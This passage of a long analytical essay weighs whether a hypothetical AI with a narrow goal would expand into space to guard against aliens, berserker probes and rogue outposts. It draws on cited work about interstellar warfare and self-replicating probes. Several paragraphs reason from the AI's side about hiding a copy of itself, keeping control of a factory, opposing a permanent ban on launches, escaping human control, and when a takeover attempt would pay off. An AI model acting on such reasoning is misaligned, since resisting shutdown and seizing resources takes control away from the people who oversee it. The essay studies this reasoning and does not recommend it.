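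The low resource requirements of expansion are a reason to expand at some point, but they don't make it urgent, since launching will take no more resources in a hundred years. The AI has to hurry only if the required resources will increase or the opportunity will vanish. Aliens a billion light-years away would cause neither within a century, and if they have already set out, the AI can't stop them from claiming most of what lies on their side of the border.

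The opportunity could vanish if the rival starts from the same place. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers two groups that leave one home system at the same time. The group with more resources sends the same probes to the same places, but faster. The weaker group can respond by giving up most targets and sending a few very fast probes to the best ones. The stronger group can do the same if it finds out, so secrecy and unpredictability become valuable. Once both sides reach the highest speed their probes can survive, the outcome depends only on luck. It may then make sense to launch probes that will probably fail, on the chance that one succeeds.

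Sandberg also shows that the first group to launch can lose. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, and it arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55%, and would need 361 years. But if it first collects matter from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It must collect for at least 7 years to win, but no more than 40, because by then the leader is too far ahead.

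A competing AI on Earth would be a much better reason for haste than aliens would. Two groups that start on the same planet can't rely on distance to protect them from each other, and a lead of a few years could decide who gets the nearby stars. This motive for grabbing resources early would exist even in a universe without aliens.

Where a civilization should expand to forestall aliens depends on how common they are. Sandberg suggests concentrating on the distance at which it expects to meet them, because nearer regions are small and likely to stay unclaimed for a while, and more distant ones will probably already be taken. If it has no idea how common aliens are, it should spread its effort over every scale up to the limit of the reachable universe. The probes that matter most for holding the border therefore have hundreds of millions of years of travel ahead of them, and on journeys that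 long, how fast they go matters far more than when they leave.

### Waiting for faster probes

Sandberg gives a simple rule for when a delay pays for itself. If a probe that leaves now travels at speed *v*₁, and one that leaves *d* years later travels at *v*₂, the later one reaches a target at distance *L* first if

*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

For a border a billion light-years away and probes that travel at half the speed of light (150,000 kilometres per second), the rule implies that a century of research is worthwhile if it makes the probes about 7.5 metres per second faster. A larger improvement would justify a longer wait. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, fission rockets can slow a probe down from 50% of the speed of light, and fusion rockets from 80%. If the AI had only fission rockets, it could wait up to 750 million years for fusion and still reach the border no later than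 if it had left immediately.

In *To reduce astronomical waste*, a blog post written after that design, Armstrong recommends patience for the same reason. Launching earlier gives a probe a fixed head start, but the benefit of higher speed grows throughout a journey of billions of years. He calculates that waiting a million years is worthwhile if it makes the probe 0.1% faster. The exception is the nearest galaxies, which are too close for a faster probe to make up the delay.

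Several readers objected that waiting works only without competitors. If everyone else is launching, a group that stays at home to do research could find the surrounding space full of rivals who can block its probes or attack it. Rivals might also claim the best places first, then copy the group's technology once it is ready. Another reader answered that the competitors would have to be close enough to stop the group while it was still doing research. In that reader's example, one group launches at 95% of the speed of light and a competitor launches at 99% a million years later. By Sandberg's rule, the competitor takes the lead about 23 million light-years out and gets everything beyond that.

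The objection about local rivals is sound, but distant aliens can't interfere with research on Earth. As the same reader noted, a slow launch now doesn't rule out a fast one later. An AI that loses nothing by launching could do both, and the first wave might even speed up the research by collecting materials. Waiting is better than doing both only if the first wave creates risks of its own, such as conflict with people or distant copies that stop sharing the AI's goal.

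One popular argument for patience applies to using resources rather than claiming them. In an interview for Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Where are the aliens?*, Sandberg describes civilizations that sleep until the universe is colder, when each unit of energy can power far more computation. They would still need monitors to keep others from taking their matter while they slept, so this is a reason to claim resources early. A later paper strongly disputed the physics behind this idea, and an AI that only needs a car to stay red has little use for the extra computation anyway.

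### Waiting to learn whether anyone is there

Waiting can give the AI information as well as better engines. Suppose that expansion is worth a hundredth of *V* if hostile aliens are on the way, that its risk and effort amount to a loss of a thousandth of *V* either way, and that the chance of such aliens is 22%. If the AI expands at once, its expected gain is 0.22 × 0.01 − 0.001, or about 0.0012 of *V*. If it could first learn for certain whether the aliens are coming, it would expand only if they were, and its expected gain would be 0.22 × (0.01 − 0.001), or about 0.002 of *V*.

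Learning the truth is thus worth about 0.0008 of *V*, while waiting a century to learn it loses less than a billionth. On these numbers, waiting a century makes sense even for a one-in-a-million chance of a conclusive answer. This result holds only if the AI gives up something by expanding. Otherwise it would expand whatever it learned, and the information would be useless to it.

An AI could do the most informative research without sending anything into space. Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate concerns how easily life begins, and the AI could study the chemistry involved for a century. Larger telescopes would help less, because they show distant galaxies as they were long ago.

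The AI could also partly reverse an early launch. A radio message sent a century after a probe travelling at half the speed of light would catch up with it in another hundred years, so the AI could still cancel the mission. For a probe at 99% of the speed of light, the message would need almost 10,000 years. But the AI would already have taken the materials, and cancelling the mission wouldn't undo any attention the launch had attracted.

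It is uncertain how much attention expansion would attract. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilization could expand discreetly with only a little more effort. A single star surrounded by solar collectors would be hard to notice from another galaxy, and the flash as a probe slows down would be brief. Light from a launch would take 2 billion years to reach a neighbour 2 billion light-years away, so staying silent for a century would delay discovery by only a century. Silence would be more useful against a quiet civilization a few thousand light-years away, because the AI could look for it before doing anything conspicuous. However, people would almost certainly be the first to notice preparations for a launch.

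### The first decades on Earth

An AI planning for aliens would begin by building industry. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and removes most of the planet's mass in the last four of 31 years. It doesn't need a large share of Earth's matter. On Earth, the AI would need rockets, factories that can make the first self-copying machines, the computers and energy to design them, and enough freedom from human control to use these resources.

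The alien threat gives the AI hardly any reason to take more than the minimum. Growth from one square kilometre to a full swarm multiplies the collecting area by about 4 × 10¹⁶ in 31 years, or roughly two years for every factor of ten. An AI that seized enough of the world's industry to start with ten times as many panels would finish about two years earlier. That would move the border with the aliens by half a light-year and, even on the generous assumption about protection, improve the AI's prospects by one three-billionth of *V*. If the seizure carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of a war with humanity that destroyed the car, a defender would be better off with the slower start.

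The same goes for stripping Earth for material, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most straightforward first step. Doing it to save a few years has almost no defensive value. An AI that was completely indifferent to people and sure to win would still do it, because even a benefit of one three-billionth would be reason enough.

The alien threat is a stronger reason to keep the option of expanding than to expand now. If people switched the AI off for good or permanently forbade it to leave Earth, it would lose all of *p* × *r* × *V*, whereas a century's delay removes only a tiny share. That loss is 0.2% of *V* with the numbers in the last example, or 22% on the generous assumption that territory makes the car completely safe. An AI that trusted people to look after the car might accept being switched off, but if it also worried about aliens, it would have a reason to hide a copy of itself,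 keep some control over a factory, or oppose a permanent ban on launches.

This doesn't necessarily make a takeover worthwhile. If the alien threat were the AI's only motive and it would lose the car in a failed attempt, a potential gain of 0.2% would justify trying only if the chance of failure was below about one in 500. The AI also might not have to do the expanding itself. If people or other AIs settled the surrounding galaxies over the following million years, they would stand between the car and the aliens. According to the delay calculation, they could start very late without weakening the barrier much. An AI that expected this could leave space to them and concentrate on the garage.

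## Whether holding more territory makes an AI safer

A ring of friendly galaxies protects the red car only if distance and resources help against an alien attack. The premise behind *r*, the extra safety that territory gives if hostile aliens come, is that distance and resources do help. Outposts could warn the AI of an attack, and their matter and energy could power its defences. Holding space would also stop an enemy from building weapons close to the car and leave the enemy less material for them.

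### Warning

Like the frontier of an expanding civilization, an attacker arrives some time after the first light that reveals it. If it sets out from a distance *D* at speed *v*, and *c* is the speed of light, the AI's warning time is

*D* × (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

if we ignore the expansion of space.

Outposts can lengthen the warning only when the attacker is too faint to see from home. If sensors surround the car and one of them notices the attacker passing, the same formula applies, with the sensor's distance in place of *D*:

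| Distance of the sensors from home | Attacker at 50% of light speed | Attacker at 99% | Attacker at 99.9999995% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-year | 1 year | 4 days | 0.16 seconds |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,000 years | 10 years | 3 minutes |
| 1 million light-years | 1 million years | 10,000 years | 2 days |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 billion years | 10 million years | 5 years |

In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) imagine a civilization traveling at the speed in the last column. Its travelers could cross the galaxy within a human lifetime, because their clocks would run 10,000 times slower than clocks on Earth. Reiss and Feng think rockets are unlikely to reach this speed, and leave open whether any object much bigger than a particle could. A laser beam gives no warning at any distance, because it arrives at the same time as the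 first light that could reveal it.

Warning of an attack is only useful if the AI can act on it. It could do little in four days, but it could build a great deal in a century. Against attackers traveling at up to 99% of light speed, sensors spread over a region the size of the Milky Way would give more than 400 years of warning. Sensors in another million galaxies would give much more, but it is hard to see how the AI would use the extra time.

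### Weapons and defences

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines a war between two galaxies, each fully controlled by a mature AI civilization. Millidge concludes that the defender has a strong advantage because the attacker has to use far more mass and energy. The argument assumes known physics and two equally capable, equally paranoid sides.

A laser is the attacker's best chance of surprise. If a civilization could aim 10³⁵ watts, less than 1% of the light of a large galaxy, at the Earth, it would deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about two thousandths of a second. But aiming would be difficult. An attacker 2.5 million light-years away, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict where stars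 and planets will be, but not where to find a habitat that changes course at random.

Beams also spread out. To focus infrared light on an Earth-sized spot from that distance, the attacker would need a mirror, or an array acting as one, a few million kilometres across, which is wider than the Sun. The required width grows with distance, and with a fixed mirror the intensity at the target falls with the square of the distance. This gives the AI a reason to want a wide buffer of territory. If it keeps enemy lasers 1,000 light-years away instead of 10, the same equipment delivers a ten-thousandth of the intensity.

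Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, and they hit hard. Reiss and Feng point out that a 2-kilogram object contains as much energy as 43 megatons of TNT. At the highest speed in the table, a 100-kilogram object would strike with about 10²³ joules, roughly the energy of the Chicxulub asteroid impact 66 million years ago.

The defender only has to make the projectile miss, though, rather than destroy it. A laser can push it sideways by vaporizing some of its surface. If a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed gains one metre per second of sideways speed a light-year away, it misses by about 35,000 kilometres, more than five times the Earth's radius. The same push from a light-hour away shifts it by only 4 kilometres. The projectile can try to steer back, so whichever side starts pushing further out has the advantage.

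According to an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a defender has about 4,000 seconds to push a projectile at this speed if it engages the projectile from a light-hour away. A defender at the target would have only 400 seconds, because it would first have to wait for light from the projectile to arrive. The defensive lasers therefore need to be stationed along the approach, which is another reason to hold some depth, though light-years are enough. The review finds other mistakes in the essay. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus light on them. The main conclusion may still hold, according to the review.

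An attacker could shorten the warning by making projectiles faster, but fast objects are hard to steer. Reiss and Feng calculate that a ship at the highest speed in the table, accelerating sideways at about one Earth gravity, would shift its path by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year. A machine could withstand more acceleration than human passengers, but the target needs very little acceleration to escape. A habitat that accelerated at a thousandth of Earth's gravity for a year would end up 5 billion kilometres off its original course, further than Neptune is from the Sun.

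Invading ships are the weakest of the three because they have to stop when they arrive. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), notes that they must carry their braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate. If the exhaust left the engine at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping each tonne from half the speed of light would take 242 tonnes of fuel. Braking ships would also point their exhaust at the defender, probably for thousands of years. Magnetic sails, which slow a ship by dragging on the thin gas between stars, would glow as well. These objections apply much less to a tiny self-replicating probe, which would be far harder to notice than a fleet.

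Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, thinks that attackers will win in the end. Stone grants that defence has usually had the advantage in war, but argues that destructive power has always been greater than the power to defend or build. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to create. Stone's clearest example for the future is vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. If someone triggered it, it would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with no warning and no possible defence.

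Lukas Finnveden replied to Stone that defenders probably have the advantage, because a long-range weapon must concentrate its energy on a tiny area and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. He added that Stone's 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey question about whether it is possible in principle, and that the survey's estimate of the probability that technology could cause it was much lower. Stone has since come to think that physics probably favours the defender.

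The most serious gap in Millidge's argument is the assumption that the two sides are equal. A civilization with a billion-year head start could hold vastly more territory and might send more projectiles than the defender can deflect. Its weapons might be no better, since both sides may have already reached the same physical limits. How much the difference in territory matters depends on how large the defender's advantage is.

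### One car or a whole civilization

Millidge's defender survives by spreading out. A civilization with billions of small habitats on random orbits can lose a tenth of them and carry on, but an AI with only one car would lose everything if that car were destroyed.

Decoys partly solve this. Suppose the AI puts the car in one of *N* identical moving garages, and the enemy can destroy *k* of them before it runs out of weapons or gives up. If the enemy can't tell the garages apart, the car's chance of being destroyed is *k*/*N*. If the enemy can destroy 100,000 garages, the risk is 10% with a million garages and 1% with ten million. The AI wouldn't need other stars for this, because the asteroid belt contains enough matter for more than 200 trillion garages weighing 10,000 tonnes each.

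An AI can evade attacks by moving only if it is willing to relocate what it protects. An AI whose goal is to keep the Solar System exactly as it is would have to defend targets that any astronomer could locate millions of years in advance. It would have to stop every shot, and *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) assumes that no defence can guarantee this. Even a defence that stopped 99.9% of attacks would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them. Keeping enemies out of range is therefore much more valuable for an AI with such a goal.

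The AI might also accept a replacement. In another discussion of Stone's post, a commenter argued that distant backups make local damage temporary, as long as someone with the same goals still has the matter to rebuild. Stone agreed, but replied that nearly all the dangers on the list spread by themselves or have unlimited range, so they would reach the backups too.

### How much territory would be enough

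*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum post, treats territory as a way to deny resources to a rival. Its example is a conflict between AIs from Earth. Companies and governments might keep their own AIs on the planet, perhaps because space is outside their mandate, while a hostile AI escapes into space. That AI might use the resources it finds there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth or to steer an asteroid into the planet. The post proposes as a general rule that a defensive AI must mobilize enough resources to beat any weapon that someone could build from the resources it leaves alone.

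A commenter objected that large structures in space are easy to wreck. A giant laser would need a thin, very wide mirror, which an AI on Earth could smash with a projectile that took far less energy and material than the mirror did. The author tended to agree, but replied that the enemy could build up its strength further out.

Both points fit into one formula. Let *T* be all the resources in a region, *R* the amount the defender holds, and *E* the number of units an attacker must spend to overcome one unit of defence. If a single enemy takes everything else, the defender can hold out as long as *E* × *R* is greater than *T* − *R*, which means that its share of the region has to exceed

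1 / (1 + *E*).

Here is what this implies for a region of 10 million galaxies, about as many as Hanson and colleagues expect one grabby civilization to hold:

| Units the attacker must spend per unit of defence | Share the defender needs | Territory the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | nearly all 10 million galaxies |
| 1 | 50% | 5 million galaxies |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 galaxies |
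| 10 million | 0.00001% | one galaxy |
| 10¹⁸ | practically zero | one star |

Nobody knows the value of *E*. Millidge's conclusion implies that it is well above 1 between galaxies, and greater distance probably raises it further. In the first row, the AI could be safe only by taking almost everything, which it can't do if other civilizations are already expanding. In the last row, one star makes the AI as safe as the whole universe would. Defensive expansion makes the most sense between these extremes, where *r* could be large.

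The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that the enemy will spend everything it has. If attacking uses up more resources than the attacker could gain, aliens who only want resources should give up long before they run out, and even a small defended territory might not be worth attacking. The table describes an enemy that hates the AI, or one that wants everything regardless of its losses.

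Occupying a galaxy could also protect a civilization by stopping new ones from evolving there. This would be the only protection against a weapon like vacuum decay, but it does nothing about civilizations that already exist. Korhonen adds that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels in most of our galaxy's star systems, so an AI that claimed neighbouring stars now would be far too late to keep them out.

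### When settlements add to the danger

Stone mainly argues that settling other stars creates new threats. If every settled system is independent and has some tiny chance per century of starting a disaster that spreads through the galaxy, with enough systems and enough time, one almost certainly will. Stone concludes that people should ban interstellar travel until they know how to govern a galaxy.

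Toby Ord answered with a simple model of how the danger changes as a civilization grows. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. As long as one survives, it can resettle the others. With *n* planets, the chance of losing everything in a century is approximately

0.1ⁿ + *n*/1,000,000.

The risk is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at seven in a million, and then rises because each additional planet adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, it is about 63% (the formula works only while the risk is small). If each planet's chance of destroying everything were one in a trillion instead, the safest number would be 12.

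Ord's model uses arbitrary numbers and includes no aliens, but it shows that about a dozen backups give an AI nearly all the benefit of having backups. Only the other benefits of territory, such as strategic depth and denying territory to rivals, could justify holding millions of galaxies, and each galaxy would have to be safe enough not to cancel out those benefits.

Several replies to Stone suggested ways to reduce the danger. Ord has long favoured binding all settlements to a common constitution, and proposed that most of them could be incapable of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, for example because they only collect energy. A commenter called Buck thought that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and enforce the rules. Stone's requirements are much stricter, and Stone remarked that some of them amount to describing God. The system of government would have to spread at least as fast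 as the settlers, resist every attempt to overthrow it, and be able to see and stop anything that might lead to disaster.

An AI that settled space with copies of itself would have an easier task than a human government, because the copies would start with its goal. Stone later traced the danger to settlements that are numerous, powerful and free to diverge from one another. An AI expanding for defence would build many powerful outposts, so its safety would depend on keeping them from diverging.

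### Outposts that drift

The speed of light makes it nearly impossible to supervise distant outposts. If an outpost 10 light-years away abandons the AI's goal, the news takes 10 years to reach home, and any response takes more than 10 years to arrive. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for taking Mercury apart, the collecting area grows tenfold about every two years. At that rate, the outpost could increase its industry ten-billion-fold before the response arrived, if it didn't run out of matter first. An outpost a million light-years away would have at least two million years before any response could reach it.

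In the earlier example, the AI meets its neighbours a billion light-years out, and its territory contains about 3.8 million galaxies. With only one outpost in each, a billion years amounts to 3.8 × 10¹⁵ outpost-years. To expect less than one defection in that time, the AI would have to keep each outpost's yearly chance of defecting below about one in four quadrillion.

Software can probably meet such a standard for simple copying. Each outpost could store many copies of its goal, compare them and correct any that differ, and a few extra copies make an undetected error far less likely. It is much less clear that accurate copying would keep behaviour the same. Outposts that learn from different experiences or redesign themselves to fight unfamiliar enemies could come to interpret the same goal differently. A goal of protecting the home system might lead one outpost to guard the border and another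 to return and seize control of the system. Monitors would help only if they didn't share the fault they were looking for, and copies of the same AI might all share it.

A rebel outpost could also be a worse enemy than the aliens. It would be closer to the car, with the AI's own technology and detailed knowledge of its defences, and it could turn hostile hundreds of millions of years before any alien arrived. In the earlier calculation about waiting for information, expansion was worth 1% of *V* if hostile aliens came, and the chance of such aliens was 22%, so territory raises the car's chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points. If the chance that a rebel outpost destroys the car is more than 0.2%, the AI is safer with no outposts.

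The strength of defence also affects this risk. If defenders have a large advantage, a rebel outpost can't do much harm to a well-prepared garage, but the AI can't retake the outpost either. Aviel Parrack raised a similar worry in reply to Stone, imagining a breakaway colony that practised torture behind defences nobody could break. An AI that cares only about its car could ignore such a colony. If attackers have the advantage, the AI could crush a rebel it caught early, but one it missed could destroy the car.

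The AI could reduce the danger by sending simple machines that watch the sky and can't reproduce, build weapons or change their own programming. These machines would be unlikely to become rivals, but they wouldn't stop an attack or keep a determined enemy from taking the galaxies they were watching.

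## Hostile self-replicating probes

A berserker probe is a self-replicating machine that spreads between stars and destroys the life or civilizations it finds. It might attack long after its builders died out. It would travel and multiply just as the AI's own probes would, but every copy would carry an instruction to attack.

### How fast berserkers could cover the galaxy

Suppose that each jump between stars is *d* light-years long, that probes travel at a share *v* of the speed of light, and that each one spends *τ* years copying itself before its offspring leave. As a share of the speed of light, the frontier then advances at

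*d* / (*d*/*v* + *τ*).

Reiss and Feng put the Milky Way's diameter at about 87,400 light-years. With jumps of 10 light-years, a wave that starts at one edge reaches the other after 8,740 jumps:

| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Copying takes 100 years | Copying takes 1,000 years | Copying takes 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 million years | 17 million years | 96 million years |
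| 10% | 1.7 million years | 9.6 million years | 88 million years |
| 50% | 1.0 million years | 8.9 million years | 88 million years |

If probes take thousands of years to copy themselves, better engines hardly speed up the wave. The number of probes doesn't limit it either, because if every probe made two copies, 37 generations would produce one for each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars. These times are somewhat too short because real routes would zigzag, but even the slowest wave would take less than 1% of the galaxy's age.

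### From Saberhagen to Brin

The name "berserker" comes from Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963 and feature war machines that have outlived the species that built them. Scientists came to the idea while debating why we see no sign of alien civilizations. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended Hart's argument to self-replicating probes. He argued that a single civilization that launched them would fill the galaxy, and concluded that there are no other civilizations because we see no probes. Kipping calls this the Hart–Tipler conjecture.

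Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes Sagan's warning that replicators would keep copying themselves until they had turned the universe into about 10⁴⁷ machines, which would then presumably eat one another. Sagan thought any civilization able to build replicators would be wise enough not to, and would destroy any that others had built.

His reply works only if practically every civilization is that careful. In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), a survey of explanations for why we have found no sign of alien civilizations, the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin considered what would happen if one were not. He supposed that for every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations that send out friendly messenger robots, one paranoid species arms its probes with bombs and has them home in on any unfamiliar radio signal. Brin wrote that this "need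 only happen once" for the galaxy to end up silent.

Brin also required explanations to allow for variety among civilizations, unless something forces them all to behave alike. An explanation in which every alien is shy or peaceful fails this test. In the conclusion reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), he names deadly probes and "ecological holocaust" as the only two hypotheses that pass this test and fit the observations. In an ecological holocaust, waves of settlers ruin the planets they occupy and then die out. Brin considers in *Xenology* whether such settlers contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but he ranks this idea near the bottom of the possibilities.

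### Why one maker is enough

Berserkers can be a threat after their builders have died out, whereas a rival civilization has to exist at the same time as the AI. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) describes the galaxy in terms of the time between one civilization arising and the next, and the lifetime of each. If a civilization arises every 10 million years and lasts for one million, the chance that another one exists in the galaxy now is about 10%, but 500 would have arisen over the past 5 billion years. The chance that at least one of those 500 has built berserkers is 5% if one civilization in 10,000 builds them, 39% if one in 1,000 does, and 99% if one in 100 does.

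Self-replicating probes could be dangerous even if their builders meant no harm. Centauri Dreams describes how exploratory probes could produce destructive offspring as errors build up in their programming. Kipping also suggests that probes might turn planets into computers, with as little regard for the inhabitants as developers have for small animals on a building site. Sandberg says in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that somebody will eventually build nearly every possible technology, perhaps "as an art project". If he is right, Sagan's universal caution is unlikely to last.

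The AI would also have fewer options against a berserker than against a living civilization. It could offer a civilization a share of the galaxies or threaten to retaliate, but a simple probe has no interests to appeal to and no authority to make a deal. In Hanson's model, a first meeting with another expanding civilization is usually at least hundreds of millions of years away, but an old berserker could already be orbiting a nearby star.

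All of this depends on other civilizations having existed. Sandberg and colleagues think this is very unlikely in our galaxy after taking into account that we see no settlers. But if berserkers killed the settlers, their absence is much weaker evidence about how common civilizations are, and the roughly even odds that Sandberg's group gave before considering it are the better starting point.

### Earth is still here

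Probes that destroy all life on sight should have destroyed life on Earth long ago. Microbes have been putting oxygen into the atmosphere for more than two billion years, and a good telescope on another world could detect that oxygen. Even the slowest wave in the table could have crossed the galaxy 20 times in that time. Brin notes that for much of its history Earth held only simple microbes, so a visiting ship could have changed the course of life here by disposing of its waste carelessly.

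Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) applied game theory to deadly probes in a conference poster, *Hunters in the dark*. In an analysis from the same year, they concluded that berserkers able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very likely have reached and destroyed humanity by now, even if they replicated slowly.

If nothing has sterilized Earth in 2 billion years, the 3/*n* rule used for the galaxy surveys gives a rough upper limit of 1.5 probe arrivals per billion years. The chance of an arrival in the next century is then below one in six million, so the AI has very little reason to hurry.

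As with the empty sky, observers are a biased sample, because sterilized planets have none. But if waves of probes passed every hundred million years, nearly all observers would live on planets where intelligence had evolved between waves. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, which would be very surprising in such a galaxy.

Brin points out that the asteroids seem untouched, but this is weaker evidence because a probe could leave little trace. Ten copies of a 500-ton probe, the mass of the conservative 1980 design, would use up a rock about 15 metres across. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* suggests that if cargo can't travel between stars, knowledge is the most valuable thing to collect from other systems, and replicators would build only probes and libraries.

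### Probes that wait for technology

In Brin's version of the berserker hypothesis, the probes respond to radio and attack only technological species, so they could have ignored Earth's microbes. Earth's two billion years without an attack, the strongest evidence against berserkers, would then count for little, because humans would have become a target only in the last century.

They do count for something, though. If a sentinel sits *D* light-years away, our signals take *D* years to reach it and its attack takes *D*/*v* years to arrive, so we should expect it after

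*D* × (1 + 1/*v*)

years. Humans have been sending out strong radio and television signals for about 90 years. If attackers travel at a tenth of the speed of light, our survival rules out only alert sentinels within about 8 light-years. At half the speed of light, the distance is 30 light-years. Brin jokes that nobody can call back the broadcasts of *I Love Lucy*, which passed the star Tau Ceti, 12 light-years away, in the early 1960s. A sentinel inside the Solar System would have heard us within hours, so a network with a radio-triggered probe at every star looks doubtful already.

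The designers of a hostile probe could choose a later trigger for its attack. In Arthur C. Clarke's story *The Sentinel*, aliens leave a device on the Moon that only a space-travelling species could find. Sandberg imagines sleeping civilizations with silent outposts that we wouldn't notice until we broke their rules. But waiting is risky for the attacker. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors would take only 31 years to build, so a sentinel 40 light-years away would first see the construction nine years after it was finished. A late trigger therefore works best with a probe in every system, close enough to act at once.

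The late trigger is also the worst version for a defender, because the probes would probably watch for self-copying machines and launches to other stars. The AI would be safe while it stayed home and would bring on the attack by trying to prevent it. In the inequality *p* × *r* × *V* > *c*, expansion would add to the footprint cost instead of reducing the threat.

There is no evidence for any particular trigger. The physicist Adrian Kent proposed the related hypothesis that aliens are common but evolution has made them inconspicuous. In *On Berserkers*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that Kent offers fragments of strategies without arguing that any one scenario is coherent. The same objection applies here, because a trigger that is always just beyond what humanity has done can explain any amount of survival.

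### Patchy coverage

The waves might have missed us. Sagan and Newman modelled expansion as a slow diffusion driven by population growth, and thought it could take up to 2 billion years to fill the galaxy. Brin calls their assumptions extremely conservative, and reports in his survey that the galaxy's rotation, which carries settled stars around with it, would cut the time to about 500 million years. Sagan and Newman's model also describes settlers who may stop having children, which is not a reason for machines built only to copy themselves to slow down.

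A percolation model offers another explanation for the gaps, in which each settlement either sends out more ships or stops for good. On a simple grid where each star has six neighbours, the expansion always dies out if fewer than about 31% of settlements continue. If half continue, it crosses the whole galaxy but misses roughly 2% of stars. Human-like colonies might well stop half the time. Probes would stop only when they broke down or found no usable material, and if 90% of them continued, they would miss about one star in a million.

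Small gaps in probe coverage would not protect Earth for long. A star moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to its neighbours travels 100 light-years in a million years, so over 2 billion years the Sun would have left any small gap and passed near systems that probes had reached. Patchy coverage can protect Earth only if most probes in the surrounding region are dead. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) examines the percolation model among other explanations, and Barlow reports that Wiley found little merit in some standard criticisms of self-replicating probes.

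### Copying errors

Errors could stop the probes altogether. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that no machine builds perfectly accurate parts, and that slightly faulty parts will build even faultier ones. If a share *e* of a probe's parts are faulty, the share in its offspring is *a* + *b* × *e*. The faults level off if *b* is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the probes no longer work. Kowald concludes that with finite resources and lifespans, the best design always ends in this breakdown. Each civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it, and we would be very unlikely to live inside one.

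This is the most interesting of the replies, but the same argument would imply that bacteria could not have lasted. They have copied themselves for more than three billion years, despite limited resources and short lives, because copies that don't work leave no descendants. Crossing the galaxy takes only 8,740 generations. If each copying had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous fault, a single line would have about a one-in-6,000 chance of getting across, but other lines would replace the failures. If the chance of a fault were one in a million, 99% of lines would get across.

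Selection might also change what the probes do. A berserker that lost its bombs would save the material and time needed to make them, so it might leave more copies than one that kept them. Over thousands of generations, berserkers could become harmless and explorers could become dangerous. Designers could slow both changes with error-checking. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales (2013)* stresses that probes, unlike living things, would be carefully designed.

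Mutant probes might also eat the others. The standard model of predators and prey has *x* prey and *y* predators, which change according to

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* − *Bxy* and d*y*/d*t* = *Cxy* − *Ey*.

In a simple predator-prey model, prey multiply at rate *A* and die when predators catch them. Predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die at rate *E*. The populations balance when the number of prey is *E*/*C*, where *C* measures how fast predators multiply for each prey available. This number is above zero because predators that eat too many prey begin to starve. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes* (2019) applies this kind of model to probes that spread across a network of stars. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes. *Slingshot Dynamics* gives another reason why they can't, since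 the prey keep moving outwards at top speed and a predator with the same engines would struggle to catch them.

An AI therefore can't count on copying errors to remove berserkers. Given these replies, life-destroying probes are very unlikely in our galaxy, while probes triggered by technology are possible but unsupported.

### What a defence would need

Berserkers need somewhere to copy themselves, a weakness that a civilization's fleet might not share. Brin's survey covers ships with a range below 5 parsecs, or about 16 light-years. If an AI held every system within 20 light-years of its home star, such probes would have no unguarded place to copy themselves within range of that star. At the density of stars near the Sun, that region would contain only about 130 stars.

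Watching those stars wouldn't be enough, because a berserker's factory, like a rebel outpost, could grow enormously before any response arrived from home. Each system would need guards that could destroy a probe within months of its landing. The guards could be built without the ability to reproduce, which would make them unlikely to become berserkers themselves.

At the earlier example's footprint cost of a billionth of *V* per system, guarding 130 systems is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing *V* by more than about one in 8 million. The rate limit from Earth's survival allows that much risk from life-destroying probes within a century or so, so an AI that cares about millions of years would have a clear reason to build the guard posts. It would still have no reason to take the rest of the galaxy for this purpose.

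Longer-range probes could fly past the guarded region without stopping, and probes built to cross between galaxies certainly could. To defend against them, the AI would need sentries around the home system and enough force there to destroy the first arrivals before they multiplied. Holding more galaxies would deprive a wave of probes of places to copy themselves only if the probes had to stop in those galaxies.

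Guards sent out by self-replicating probes could also attract the civilizations Sagan described, which destroy any replicators they find. Such a civilization could not easily tell that the approaching machines were guarding a car.

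## Dark forest reasoning and the case for striking first

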